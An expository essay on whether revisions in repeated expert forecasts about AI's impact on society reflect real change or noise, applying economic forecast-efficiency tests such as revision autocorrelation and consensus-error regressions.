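# Testing whether changes in expert forecasts about AI reflect real social change or noise

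## What a change in an expert forecast can and cannot show

Several research groups repeatedly ask experts the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI) to track how their opinions change. The people who answer form a panel, each round of questions is a wave, and a revision is the change in a forecast of the same quantity from one date to the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an example (superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record). In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked AI experts how large AI's effect on human society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

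Even if the answers keep rising like this, a little in every wave, the rise may not reflect AI's spread through society. Experts who had foreseen the whole process would give the same answer about 2040 every time, however fast AI was spreading. Answers might also rise even though the experts had learned nothing, because a month of excited headlines had changed their mood. Economists met the same difficulty earlier with repeated forecasts of growth and inflation, and much of what they worked out applies here.

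The difficulty matters most for structural change, which is a slow shift in how a society works, such as who makes decisions or earns income. No single event marks such a shift. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen inside a government. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, as soldiers, and as officials who apply the law with some discretion and can refuse an order. AI systems work without pause, apply policy more consistently and may cost less in the long run, so a ministry has good reasons to hand over its administrative work piece by piece. Services may well improve at each step, and elections continue, but citizens lose influence because the state depends on them less.

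No one could point to a particular day and say that this had happened, and the familiar statistics do not settle whether it has begun. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, and one long series they cite, the share of US output paid to labour, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Expert panels are of interest because, if the people who know most about AI keep raising their forecasts, they may be picking up a change that the statistics do not yet show.

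### Fixed dates and moving dates

Whether a rise in the answers means anything depends first on whether the question stayed the same. A fixed-event forecast is a repeated forecast of one outcome at one date, such as AI's share of work hours in 2040. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, take their examples from economic growth. In April 2022 the German federal government predicted growth of 2.2% for that year, and in July the European Commission predicted 1.4%. Both forecasts concern the same twelve months. (The gap between them is not a revision, though, since two different bodies made them.)

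Forecasts of a fixed event get easier as its date approaches. Krüger and Plett estimate that in mid-September, a German growth forecast for the current year has an 80% prediction interval of about ±0.35 percentage points, compared with about ±2 points for the following year. A half-point revision in September would therefore be very unusual for the current year's forecast but ordinary for the next year's.

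In a rolling-horizon forecast, the target date moves with the survey date, as in "ten years from now". Krüger and Plett call this a "fixed-horizon" forecast, but *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, a study of forecasts from 1978 to 1982, uses "Fixed Horizon" for repeated forecasts of the same event.

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks for both in its quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, by Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, reviews the survey's history. In early 2024, the bank asked for forecasts for the calendar years 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028, and for points one and two years beyond the latest data, which for inflation meant December 2024 and December 2025. The most distant calendar year is always four or five years ahead, so that target also moves over the life of the survey.

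This matters for one of the survey's best-known results. Forecasts of longer-term growth in the euro area fell from 2.7% in 2001 to around 1.3% some two decades later. Allayioti and colleagues describe this as a systematic downward revision, but strictly it need not be one, because the forecasts were for different years. Forecasters in 2001 were predicting growth in 2005 or 2006, while those in early 2024 were predicting growth in 2028. A forecaster who had always expected growth to slow, and never changed her forecast for any year, would have produced the same decline. Many forecasters probably did change their minds, but the series alone cannot show that.

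### Why a rational forecast has no foreseeable direction

On a fixed-event question, a sensible person's answers should not move in a direction that could have been predicted. *Beliefs Across Time*, by Denain and Steinhardt, illustrates this with a weather forecaster who predicts every Monday, and again every Tuesday, whether it will rain on Friday. If he answers 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday, at least one of those answers must be wrong on average, because the share of Fridays with rain cannot be both 80% and 20%. After a few weeks he should notice the pattern and change his Monday number. But if he answers 50% every Monday and then, after watching a television forecast, moves to 60% in half of the weeks and 40% in the other half, there is no such problem. His answers change every week, but nobody could have known on Monday whether they would rise or fall.

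The second forecaster's answers form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. The general proof takes a few lines. Let $Y$ be the quantity in question, say AI's share of some kind of work in 2040, and let $I_t$ be everything that the forecaster knows at date $t$. Her forecast is the expected value of $Y$ given what she knows:

$$F_t = E[Y \mid I_t]$$

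She forgets nothing, so what she knows next year, $I_{t+1}$, includes what she knows now. The law of iterated expectations covers exactly this situation: if one takes the expectation that a better-informed person would hold, and averages it over everything that person might have learned, the result is the expectation one holds already. So

$$E[F_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\,\big] = E[Y \mid I_t] = F_t$$

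Subtracting $F_t$ from both ends shows that the expected revision is zero. The forecaster's past forecasts are part of what she knows, so they cannot help to predict her next revision. Economists call this weak efficiency, meaning that past revisions do not help to predict later revisions or the final forecast error. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned it into a practical test, which checks whether successive revisions are correlated.

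The averages in the proof use the forecaster's own probabilities. An outsider who collects her forecasts will see revisions that average zero only if those probabilities match how often events actually happen. For this reason, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) assumes that the person starts from the correct prior probability. A forecaster who starts with a mistaken picture of the economy can update correctly on every new figure and still revise in one direction for years.

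A forecast with "no foreseeable direction" can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who wins an election only if he gets through the rest of the campaign without a gaffe. If three weeks remain and each carries a 10% chance of a gaffe, his chance of winning starts at 72.9% and rises to 81%, 90% and then 100% as each week passes without one. An observer will usually see the forecast rise every week. The forecaster is still doing nothing wrong, because each week a 90% chance of a small rise balances a 10% chance of a fall to zero.

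A single forecast that rises steadily is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. Augenblick and Rabin prove a stronger result for forecasts of quantities. If nothing limits how extreme the outcome could be, then for any sequence of expected values there are circumstances in which a rational person would very probably produce it. Judging a panel requires many questions or many people, and some idea of how large a surprise was possible.

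### Which numbers the rule covers

The proof relies on the average of a sum being equal to the sum of the averages, so it applies to any forecast that is an expected value. This includes a probability, which is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It also includes an expected share and a person's expected level on the Forecasting Research Institute's scale. The proof does not apply to the level a person considers most likely, or to several figures that AI surveys publish more often.

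Median dates are the most important exception. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI milestone arrives in 2035 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060. Her median date is 2035. A report due next year is equally likely to raise the 60% to 90% or lower it to 30%. The average is still 60%, as it should be. But her median will stay at 2035 if the probability rises and jump to 2060 if it falls. She can therefore expect her median next year to be 12.5 years later on average, even though she is making no mistake. Her mean date, by contrast, is 2045 now and will still be 2045 on average next year. Survey researchers have a good reason to prefer medians, since a mean date does not exist once somebody gives any weight to "never". They can avoid the predictable shift in medians by using the probability that the milestone arrives by a stated year.

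Something similar happens when a researcher takes the median across a panel. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 20%, 30% and 80%, and only the second will receive news, which is equally likely to move her forecast to 10% or 50%. The panel's median is 30% today and will become either 20% or 50%, an average of 35%, even though each person's own forecast is a martingale. The panel's mean does not drift in this example, but it can in others where the members hold different information.

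Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because they stretch out probabilities near 0 and 1. Log-odds break the rule for the same reason that medians do. If a forecaster at 20% will move to 5% or 35% with equal chances, her expected probability stays at 20%, but her log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.78 on average.

Probabilities inferred from market prices also need careful interpretation. *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2022) studies those inferred from the prices of stock-index options. Investors pay extra for a contract that pays out when they would otherwise be poor, so its price reflects both how likely they think that outcome is and how much they would value the money if it happened. The implied probability therefore need not be a martingale, even when all the investors' beliefs are.

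### Foreseen change and surprise

In a hypothetical ministry, AI handles 10% of the casework in 2026, such as applications for benefits and permits, and everyone expects that share to grow by 2 percentage points a year. Each year a researcher asks a panel what the share is now, what it will be in ten years, and what it will be in 2040. The table shows how a rational panel would answer in 2026 and 2030 if all goes as expected, and in 2027 under three different assumptions.

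| Survey year and news | Share now | Ten years ahead | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| 2027, growth as expected | 12% | 32% | 38% |
| 2030, growth as expected | 18% | 38% | 38% |
| 2027, reading of 13%, old rate kept | 13% | 33% | 39% |
| 2027, reading of 13%, rate revised to 3 points | 13% | 43% | 52% |

In the first three rows, the ministry is changing fast. AI's share of the work nearly doubles in four years, and the panel expects it to reach almost four times its starting level by 2040. The ten-years-ahead forecast rises along with AI's share, but the forecast for 2040 stays the same because it already included this growth. A researcher who looked only at the fixed-event question might conclude that the ministry was not changing.

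The forecast for 2040 moves only when something unexpected happens, and how far it moves depends on how the panel interprets the surprise. In 2027, the forecast equals the current reading plus thirteen times the yearly growth. If a reading comes in one point above expectations and the panel thinks the ministry just had a good year, the forecast rises by one point. If the panel decides that growth has permanently sped up by a point a year, the forecast rises by another thirteen points. So a large revision to a distant forecast mostly reflects a changed view of the growth rate, which a single year's data can hardly establish.

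A panel that thought the two interpretations equally likely would forecast 45.5%. If the 2028 reading were 15%, the panel would take it as evidence of the old rate and lower its forecast back to 39%. If the reading were 16%, it would take that as evidence of the new rate and raise its forecast to 52%. Either way the panel would revise its forecast by 6.5 points, but nobody can tell in 2027 whether the revision will be up or down.

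The forecast can also rise before anything changes at the ministry. If the share were still 10% in 2027 but parliament had just ordered that machines take over most casework by 2035, forecasters would be right to raise their 2040 forecast sharply. A fixed-event forecast thus reflects information about the whole path. To find out whether the change has already begun, one has to look at the ministry itself.

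The institute's experts were asked about 2040 both times. If they were forecasting rationally, the rise from 7.86 to 8.06 measures how far the evidence of those nine months went beyond what they had already expected, averaged over people who had expected different things. It does not measure how much AI's influence grew in that time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed to a similar pattern in worries about AI. When a company releases a new model and people try it, many who were not worried before become much more worried. He writes that this makes sense if they did not expect AI to get so much better so soon. People who did expect it had no reason to wait for the release before worrying.

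### What else can move an answer

All of this assumes that the panellists are rational and that their answers express their beliefs. Answers can also drift for reasons other than real surprise. Panellists may update slowly, so that news from one spring affects their answers over several waves. Reporting noise may also change the answers, as when a panellist whose belief has not changed writes 30% in one wave and 35% in the next because she rounds differently or guesses afresh. The general mood or a prominent news story may push answers further than the content of the news justifies. Panellists may herd, moving towards other people's forecasts for reasons other than the information those forecasts carry. The membership of the panel may change between waves. Panellists may also come to interpret the question differently, even if its wording stays the same.

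The last two can be large. The ECB's survey has had about 75 active forecasters on average. Allayioti and colleagues calculate that without new recruits the number would have fallen to around 50, so even a well-run panel replaces many of its members over the years. Comparing only forecasters who answered in both waves, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, removes this problem.

Forecasts depend on how respondents understand the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates of when advanced AI will arrive by ten to fifteen years. The gap between definitions is far wider. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If respondents drifted even part of the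 way from one reading of a question to another, the result could look like a substantial change of mind.

Some of the rival explanations can occur alongside real surprise. Slow updaters have learned something true but report it late, so their forecasts reflect a real change, but later than it happened. Noise is less of a problem in a large panel than in a small one because individual errors tend to cancel in the average. In one person's record, it appears as answers that move more than the person's growing certainty can explain. Mood is the hardest to separate from surprise because the same event usually causes both. A striking new model gives experts good reason to revise their forecasts, but it also brings a burst of news coverage that can affect their mood.

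Agreement between expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power is weaker evidence than it seems. The methods differ, but the people who answer the surveys, trade in the markets and choose the models' assumptions follow the same news, so a single surprise or bout of excitement could move all three. Sarma and colleagues note that all three have moved towards earlier dates. They take this consistency across independent methods as strengthening the signal, while warning that every method has serious limitations.

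### Efficient forecasts can still be wrong

A panel might pass every test for slow updating and excessive movement and still be badly wrong about 2040. Those tests check efficiency, which in Nordhaus's original sense is how fully a forecast incorporates information. Accuracy also depends on how good the information is and whether the forecaster understands what it implies.

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can miss a lot. A person who updates correctly but misunderstands what the signals mean can pass it, at least until the outcome is known and someone adds it to the record. So can a person who ignores a piece of evidence altogether, since her answers match those of a rational person who never saw it. A failed test shows that something is wrong with a series of probabilities, but Denain and Steinhardt point out that it does not show how to correct them.

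Inefficient forecasters can be more accurate than efficient ones. Suppose two people forecast each year what share of the ministry's casework AI will do in 2040. One reads nothing about the ministry and always answers 38%. He never revises, so no test will find a pattern in his revisions. The other follows the subject closely but adjusts too slowly to what she learns, and her answers go from 42% to 46% to 50% to 54%. If she revises this way on many questions, she fails the test, because anyone could have predicted her next step. But if AI's share turns out to be 60%, her forecast was closer than his every year.

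## Economic forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s: testing for momentum in revisions

If a forecaster adjusts too slowly, each of her revisions resembles the one before, so the problem can be detected long before the outcome is known. In the early 1980s the economists William Nordhaus and Steven Durlauf tested professional forecasts of the American economy for this pattern. Their *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* covers about 1,200 revisions between 1978 and 1982, by four major forecasters and by the consensus (the mean or median of a panel's forecasts). Rational forecasters would have revised up and down at random. Instead, the forecasts adjusted slowly to news, which suggested that forecasters disliked looking inconsistent and so avoided large, sudden changes. There were also hints that they moved towards one another.

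Nordhaus then made the method general. Most earlier studies had compared forecasts of many different events with the outcomes, and he expected revisions to give a more powerful test in some circumstances. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, explain one reason. Someone who predicts inflation a year ahead, every month, makes twelve forecasts before she learns how the first one turned out. An unexpected fall in the exchange rate can cause errors in all twelve, so her errors will be correlated even if she did nothing wrong. Revisions to a forecast of one fixed event do not overlap in this way. Researchers can also test revisions to forecasts about 2040 without waiting until 2040.

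### Two conditions and one regression

As before, $F_t$ is the forecast of $Y$ at date $t$. Let $R_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$ be the latest revision and $e_t = Y - F_t$ the error that remains. Weak efficiency then consists of two conditions:

$$E[e_t \mid R_t, R_{t-1}, \dots] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[R_{t+1} \mid R_t, R_{t-1}, \dots] = 0$$

The first condition concerns the remaining error and the second the next revision, and each implies the other. When the outcome arrives, at date $T$, the forecast becomes the outcome, so today's error is the sum of all the revisions still to come:

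$$e_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

If none of those revisions is predictable, their sum is not predictable either. The converse also holds, because the next revision is today's error minus the next one, $e_t - e_{t+1}$. If past revisions predict neither error, they cannot predict the difference.

The usual test is a regression of each revision on the one before:

$$R_t = a + b\,R_{t-1} + u_t$$

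Here $u_t$ is the part of the revision that the previous one does not predict. Weak efficiency requires the slope $b$ to be zero. A positive slope is momentum, meaning that a rise tends to follow a rise, and a negative slope is reversal. Suppose a panel raises its forecast of AI's share of a ministry's casework in 2040 from 38% to 40%. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is 0.4, the forecast will on average rise by another 0.8 points at the next revision, then by 0.32, and so on, until it settles at about 41.3%. If $b$ is instead −0.4, it will on average fall back to 39.2% at the next revision.

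The intercept $a$ should also be zero, since a panel that revises upwards by half a point on average is predictable whatever its slope. In a single series it can be hard to tell a nonzero intercept from a nonzero slope. The slow forecaster whose answers rose from 42% to 54% revised by four points every time, so the intercept alone fits her revisions, and the slope can't be estimated because they don't vary. Detecting her slowness requires comparing questions on which she revised by different amounts.

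### What the early tests found

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation between revisions was positive in 50 of his 51 tests. If the forecasts had been efficient, roughly half the correlations should have been negative. The 51 results are not independent, because a jump in the oil price changes forecasts of oil, energy use and growth at once. A count of signs also does not measure how strong the momentum was. Still, luck alone is unlikely to produce only one negative result in 51.

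Later studies found much more variety. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, collected the slopes that other researchers had reported, and these are some of the averages:

| Forecasts | Average slope |
|---|---|
| US corn harvest | 0.40 |
| Growth, 18 industrialised countries | 0.33 |
| Growth, 12 countries | 0.31 |
| US soybean harvest | 0.21 |
| Inflation, 12 countries | 0.16 |
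| Growth, G7 countries | 0.09 |
| Inflation, G7 countries | −0.04 |
| Inflation, UK | −0.23 |
| Growth, UK | −0.41 |

Harvest forecasts show what such slopes mean in practice. The US Department of Agriculture publishes its first corn forecast in August, revises it in September, October and November, and normally settles the figure in January. Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2004), in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, compared each month's revisions with the previous month's over 33 seasons from 1970 onwards. The slopes ran from 0.25 to 0.79 for corn and from 0.08 to 0.32 for soybeans. Every time the department raised its corn forecast in October, it raised it again in November.

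In August 1995 the department forecast 8,122 million bushels of corn. It cut the forecast to 7,832 million in September, and the final figure was 7,374 million. Isengildina and colleagues estimate that the September revision should have been 1.41 times as large. That would have lowered the forecast to 7,717 million and the error from about 6.0% to 4.6%. Such corrections would have reduced the typical error by 13% for corn and 3% for soybeans. These reductions are upper limits because Isengildina and colleagues estimated the corrections from the same seasons they applied them to.

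People in the grain trade already knew about this momentum. In September 1999 a market advisory service noted that some private estimates were as much as 400 million bushels below the department's August figure, but that few people expected the department to cut its figure by more than 200 million. Momentum does less harm when readers of a forecast allow for it.

### Why forecasters might smooth

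Nordhaus suggested that bureaucratic organisations may smooth their forecasts on purpose, because efficient forecasts would jump about too much. He and Durlauf also argued that stable forecasts protect a forecaster's credibility. An institute that cuts its growth forecast from 3% to 1% in one month is admitting that last month's figure was badly wrong. It looks steadier if it publishes 2.3%, then 1.6%, then 1%, but for two months its clients get forecasts that it no longer believes.

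This explanation also affects how revisions should be tested. Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Robust Evaluation of Fixed-Event Forecast Rationality*, show that if large changes damage a forecaster's credibility, revisions are unlikely to follow the normal distribution that standard tests assume. They designed a test that does not depend on that assumption, applied it to monthly forecasts from four British institutions, and concluded that some of the forecasts were rational.

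Momentum in the harvest forecasts could instead come from poor information. The Agricultural & Applied Economics Association's *Information Rigidities in USDA Production Forecasts* describes later research that found no significant evidence of strategic smoothing. According to that research, the department's forecasters put between 20% and 50% of the weight on previous information when they forecast production, because new information is too costly to collect or too noisy. Poor information alone would not make one rational person's revisions predictable, but a department combines reports from many people, and averaging can create momentum even when no individual's revisions show any.

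If an AI panel showed momentum for either reason, its latest revision would be smaller than the new evidence warranted. Concern for credibility should be weaker among panellists who answer anonymously than among forecasters who publish under their own names.

### Negative slopes and unequal costs

The two negative UK figures in the table come from *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997), which studied forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Clements treated negative autocorrelation as a failure of weak efficiency that needs its own interpretation, since smoothing cannot explain it. Researchers usually interpret it as over-reaction, in which forecasters revise too far and then partly reverse the revision.

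Chang and colleagues object that the sign of the slope cannot establish either smoothing or over-reaction. They treat a published forecast as an econometric model's output plus the expert's intuitive adjustment. The slope then depends on how successive adjustments relate to each other and to current and earlier news, so experts with very different habits can produce the same slope. If the adjustments are unrelated to the news, the slope will usually be negative even though the expert is not over-reacting. Reporting noise in a survey has the same effect. Finding out what the expert is doing requires separate estimates of the model's forecast and the adjustment.

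Clements also considered forecasters for whom an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. Economists describe such preferences with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the expected value, and everything above about rational revisions applies. But an official who budgets for unemployment benefits may get into far more trouble if the money runs out than if some is left over, so she has good reason to forecast above her expected value.

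How far above depends on how uncertain she is. For one standard asymmetric loss function, known as linex, and a normally distributed outcome, the best forecast is

$$F_t = \mu_t + \frac{a}{2}\,\sigma_t^2$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected value, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the outcome given what she knows, and $a$ (not the intercept of the regression) measures how much worse it is to forecast too low. Say she expects spending of 100 throughout, $a$ is 0.2, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 8 to 5 to 2 as the year goes on. Her forecasts will be 110, 106.4, 102.5 and 100.4. She has revised downwards three times in a row, although her expectation never changed.

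With data on many years, a researcher could remove this pattern by subtracting the average revision at each stage of the year, but that would not be enough if uncertainty also changes with events. After a financial shock, uncertainty may rise suddenly and then fall over several quarters. The official's safety margin would widen and narrow with it, making her revisions partly predictable. She would then fail the test of weak efficiency even though her forecasts are rational given how she weighs the two kinds of error. An AI expert who thinks it worse to underestimate AI than to overestimate it could produce a similar decline as 2040 approaches, if he reports a cautiously high figure when asked for his expected value.

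### How many revisions the test needs

The slope equals the correlation between successive revisions when the revisions are of similar size throughout. A correlation of 0.3 would be substantial momentum, near the upper end of the values in the table. Detecting it takes a surprising amount of data.

The standard calculation uses a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. If $r$ is the correlation in a sample of $N$ independent pairs, then

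$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

is approximately normal with variance $1/(N-3)$, as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires $z$ to be 1.96 standard errors away from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a $z$ of 0.3095, so

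$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.3095}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

Each pair consists of two successive revisions, so 85 pairs require 87 forecasts. A panel that answers one question every quarter would take 21.5 years to supply them, and one that answers once a year would take 86 years. Detecting stronger momentum requires fewer pairs, 47 for a correlation of 0.4 and 30 for 0.5, but detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires 783.

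Few forecasts of a single event come close to this. Bakhshi and colleagues used a survey by the bank Merrill Lynch, in which about 70 fund managers forecast UK inflation for a given December every month for roughly two years. This gave about 20 pairs of average revisions for each December. With 20 pairs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.6 or higher, which is larger than any slope in the table. Finding no momentum in forecasts for one question is therefore usually weak evidence that there is none.

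### Pooling questions

Clements dealt with the shortage by pooling events, which means estimating one slope from the revisions to many forecasts together. If an institute forecasts growth for each calendar year eight times, each target year gives seven revisions, and so six pairs of consecutive revisions. Fifteen target years give 90 pairs. Adding forecasts of inflation and unemployment would triple that number without waiting for more years of data.

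Pooling assumes that the same slope applies everywhere. If forecasters smooth on some questions and over-react on others, the two can cancel and leave a pooled slope close to zero. Slopes can also change over time. In the corn forecasts, the pooled slope rose from 0.30 in the seasons up to 1984 to 0.58 in the seasons from 1986 onward, though the evidence for a real shift was marginal. Isengildina, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) found in *Smoothing in USDA's Commodity Forecasts* that the department's smoothing coefficients were highly unstable.

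Revisions must also be comparable in size, because ordinary regression gives large revisions the most influence. The corn forecast's first revision of the season was typically more than twice as large as its last, but the slope stayed at about 0.4 when Isengildina and colleagues allowed for this. An AI survey may mix shares of work hours with billions of dollars, in which case the researcher would have to divide each question's revisions by their typical size before pooling them.

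Differences in average revisions between questions can also look like momentum. Suppose forecasts on one question happen to rise by about two points in every wave and those on another fall by about two. A regression that pools them with a common intercept will show strong momentum, even if the revisions to each question vary at random around its average. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore also ran their regressions with a separate intercept for each event. This works badly in a short panel. With only two revisions per question, subtracting the question's average leaves two numbers that are exact opposites, such as +1 and −1, so the correlation is −1 whatever the forecasters did.

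The most demanding assumption is that the pairs are independent. A fall in the exchange rate leads a fund manager to raise her inflation forecasts for this December and for next December too, so the two revisions largely repeat the same news. When Bakhshi and colleagues pooled their seven Decembers and ignored this, they rejected the hypothesis that revisions averaged zero and had no correlation with earlier ones. The p-value was 1% or less. When they allowed for shared news it rose to 17%, and the rejection disappeared. The standard error of the slope went from 0.09 to 0.13, roughly what one would get by throwing away half of the data. (The correction did not deal with the fund managers' own tendency to move together, because the data were already averages across them.)

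An AI survey with many questions has this problem in a more serious form, because one striking new model can move nearly every answer. Suppose a panel answers 85 questions in three successive waves, which gives one pair of revisions per question. If the revisions to any two questions in the same interval have a correlation $c$, and there is no momentum, the $n$ pairs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c^2}$$

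independent ones. With $c$ at 0.5, the 85 pairs are worth just under four, and no number of extra questions would raise the figure above four. More waves would help. A quarterly survey of the same 85 questions would reach the equivalent of 85 independent pairs in a little under six years, compared with more than twenty-one for a single question.

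## Professional forecasters and stock analysts: why a panel's average drifts when its members do not

Averaging can create momentum. Suppose 27 people forecast the same quantity and all answer 0. News then arrives that justifies a forecast of 10. Not everyone follows the subject closely, so in each wave only a third of those who have not yet learned the news learn it, and they go straight to 10.

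| Wave | Members who move | Members now at 10 | Mean | Change in mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 10 |

Each change in the mean is two-thirds the size of the one before, so the mean shows strong momentum even though no member moves more than once. The median stays at 0 in the first wave and jumps to 10 in the second, by which time more than half of the panel has moved.

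All the evidence arrived before the first wave, but someone who saw only the mean might think it had built up over three waves. A smooth rise in an AI panel's average could likewise be a delayed response to a single event, such as the release of one model, even though it looks like the result of slow social change.

### Measuring how fast a panel takes in news

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found a way to estimate this delay from published averages. Their *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. They regressed the error that remains in the consensus forecast on the latest revision to it. With $\bar F_t$ for the panel's mean forecast of $Y$ at date $t$, the regression is

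$$Y - \bar F_t = c + \beta\,(\bar F_t - \bar F_{t-1}) + u_t$$

If the average is weakly efficient, $\beta$ is zero. A positive $\beta$ means revisions to the average tend to be too small. In the example, the mean has risen by 3.3 after the first wave and is still 6.7 too low. After the second, it has risen by another 2.2 and is still 4.4 too low. The remaining error is twice the latest revision both times, so $\beta$ is 2.

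Economists have two main explanations for a positive slope. Under sticky information, people update only sometimes. Let $x_t$ be the forecast that someone with all the available information would make, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the panel that does not update in a given wave. If chance decides who updates, the non-updaters' average is still $\bar F_{t-1}$, while everyone else moves to $x_t$:

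$$\bar F_t = \lambda \bar F_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,x_t$$

The mean has therefore covered a share $1-\lambda$ of the distance from $\bar F_{t-1}$ to $x_t$, and a share $\lambda$ remains. Dividing what remains by what the mean has covered gives

$$x_t - \bar F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(\bar F_t - \bar F_{t-1})$$

The outcome $Y$ differs from $x_t$ only because of later surprises, which nobody can predict at date $t$. So the regression's slope is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. In the example, $\lambda$ is two-thirds, so the slope is 2.

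Under noisy information, everyone updates in every wave, but each person sees a different and imperfect signal. Forecaster $i$ observes $s_{i,t} = x_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$, where $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is an error of her own. She knows that her signal is partly wrong, so she moves only a fraction $G$ of the way towards it:

$$F_{i,t} = F_{i,t-1} + G\,(s_{i,t} - F_{i,t-1})$$

In a large panel the individual errors cancel, and the mean follows the same equation as before with $1-G$ in place of $\lambda$, so the slope is $(1-G)/G$. Each forecaster is sensibly cautious about her own signal, but the average of all the signals is much more reliable than any one of them, so the panel as a whole is too cautious.

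Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.2 for US inflation, according to *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020), which extended their work. Under sticky information, a slope of 1.2 means about 55% of forecasters do not update in a given quarter, so a typical forecaster updates every six or seven months. Under noisy information, it means forecasters give a weight of about 45% to new information and 55% to their previous forecast. Either way, each revision of the average forecast would typically be followed by another about 55% as large. Across 13 economic variables, the slope averaged about 0.7, which implies that the average forecast leaves out about 41% of the news each quarter.

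Individual forecasts can show which explanation is right, but averages cannot. On the same measure of inflation, with data up to 2016, Bordalo and colleagues estimate a slope of 1.41. If sticky information were the whole explanation, that slope would imply that about 59% of forecasters left their forecasts unchanged each quarter. Only about 5% did, though some of the changes may have been trivial because the study counted any change of at least 0.01 percentage points as a revision. In 78% of quarters, fewer than four-fifths of forecasters revised in the same direction. This looks much more like a panel whose members see different signals than one in which most members don't update their forecasts.

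### Individuals who go too far

Noisy information makes a further prediction. If each forecaster handles her own signal rationally, her own revisions should not predict her own errors, even though the panel's average revision predicts the panel's average error. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by running the same regression on individual forecasts. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 anonymous participants at a time, and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 named financial institutions. Together the two surveys gave them 22 series of forecasts, including these:

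| Forecast | Slope for the consensus | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Real GDP | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

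All the figures in the table come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and the individual slope was negative in 14. A negative individual slope means that forecasters who raise their forecasts tend to end up too high. But individuals under-reacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. For inflation, the best-known case of a slow consensus, the individual slope was too close to zero to tell whether individuals over-reacted or under-reacted.

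Most members of a panel can over-react while their average under-reacts, because the two slopes measure different things. Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of 0 and receives a signal so noisy that a rational forecaster would move 40% of the way towards it. Someone whose signal is 10 should then forecast 4, because high signals are partly luck. If she over-reacts by half, she forecasts 6. Over many such occasions the true value will average 4, so she overshoots by 2 for every 6 that she revises, which gives a slope of −0.33.

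Now suppose the right answer is 10. Individual signals vary but average 10, so the mean forecast is 6. The mean has risen by 6 and is still 4 too low, which gives a slope of 4/6, or 0.67. The average under-reacts because no one has seen the other members' signals, even though each person puts too much weight on her own. In general, if forecasters react $1+\theta$ times as strongly as they should, the average still under-reacts as long as $(1+\theta)G$ is less than 1.

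Bordalo and colleagues estimate that $\theta$ is about 0.5 on average, as in the example. They attribute the over-reaction to what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called representativeness. When news makes an outcome more likely, that outcome comes to mind more easily, and people overestimate its probability even if it remains unlikely.

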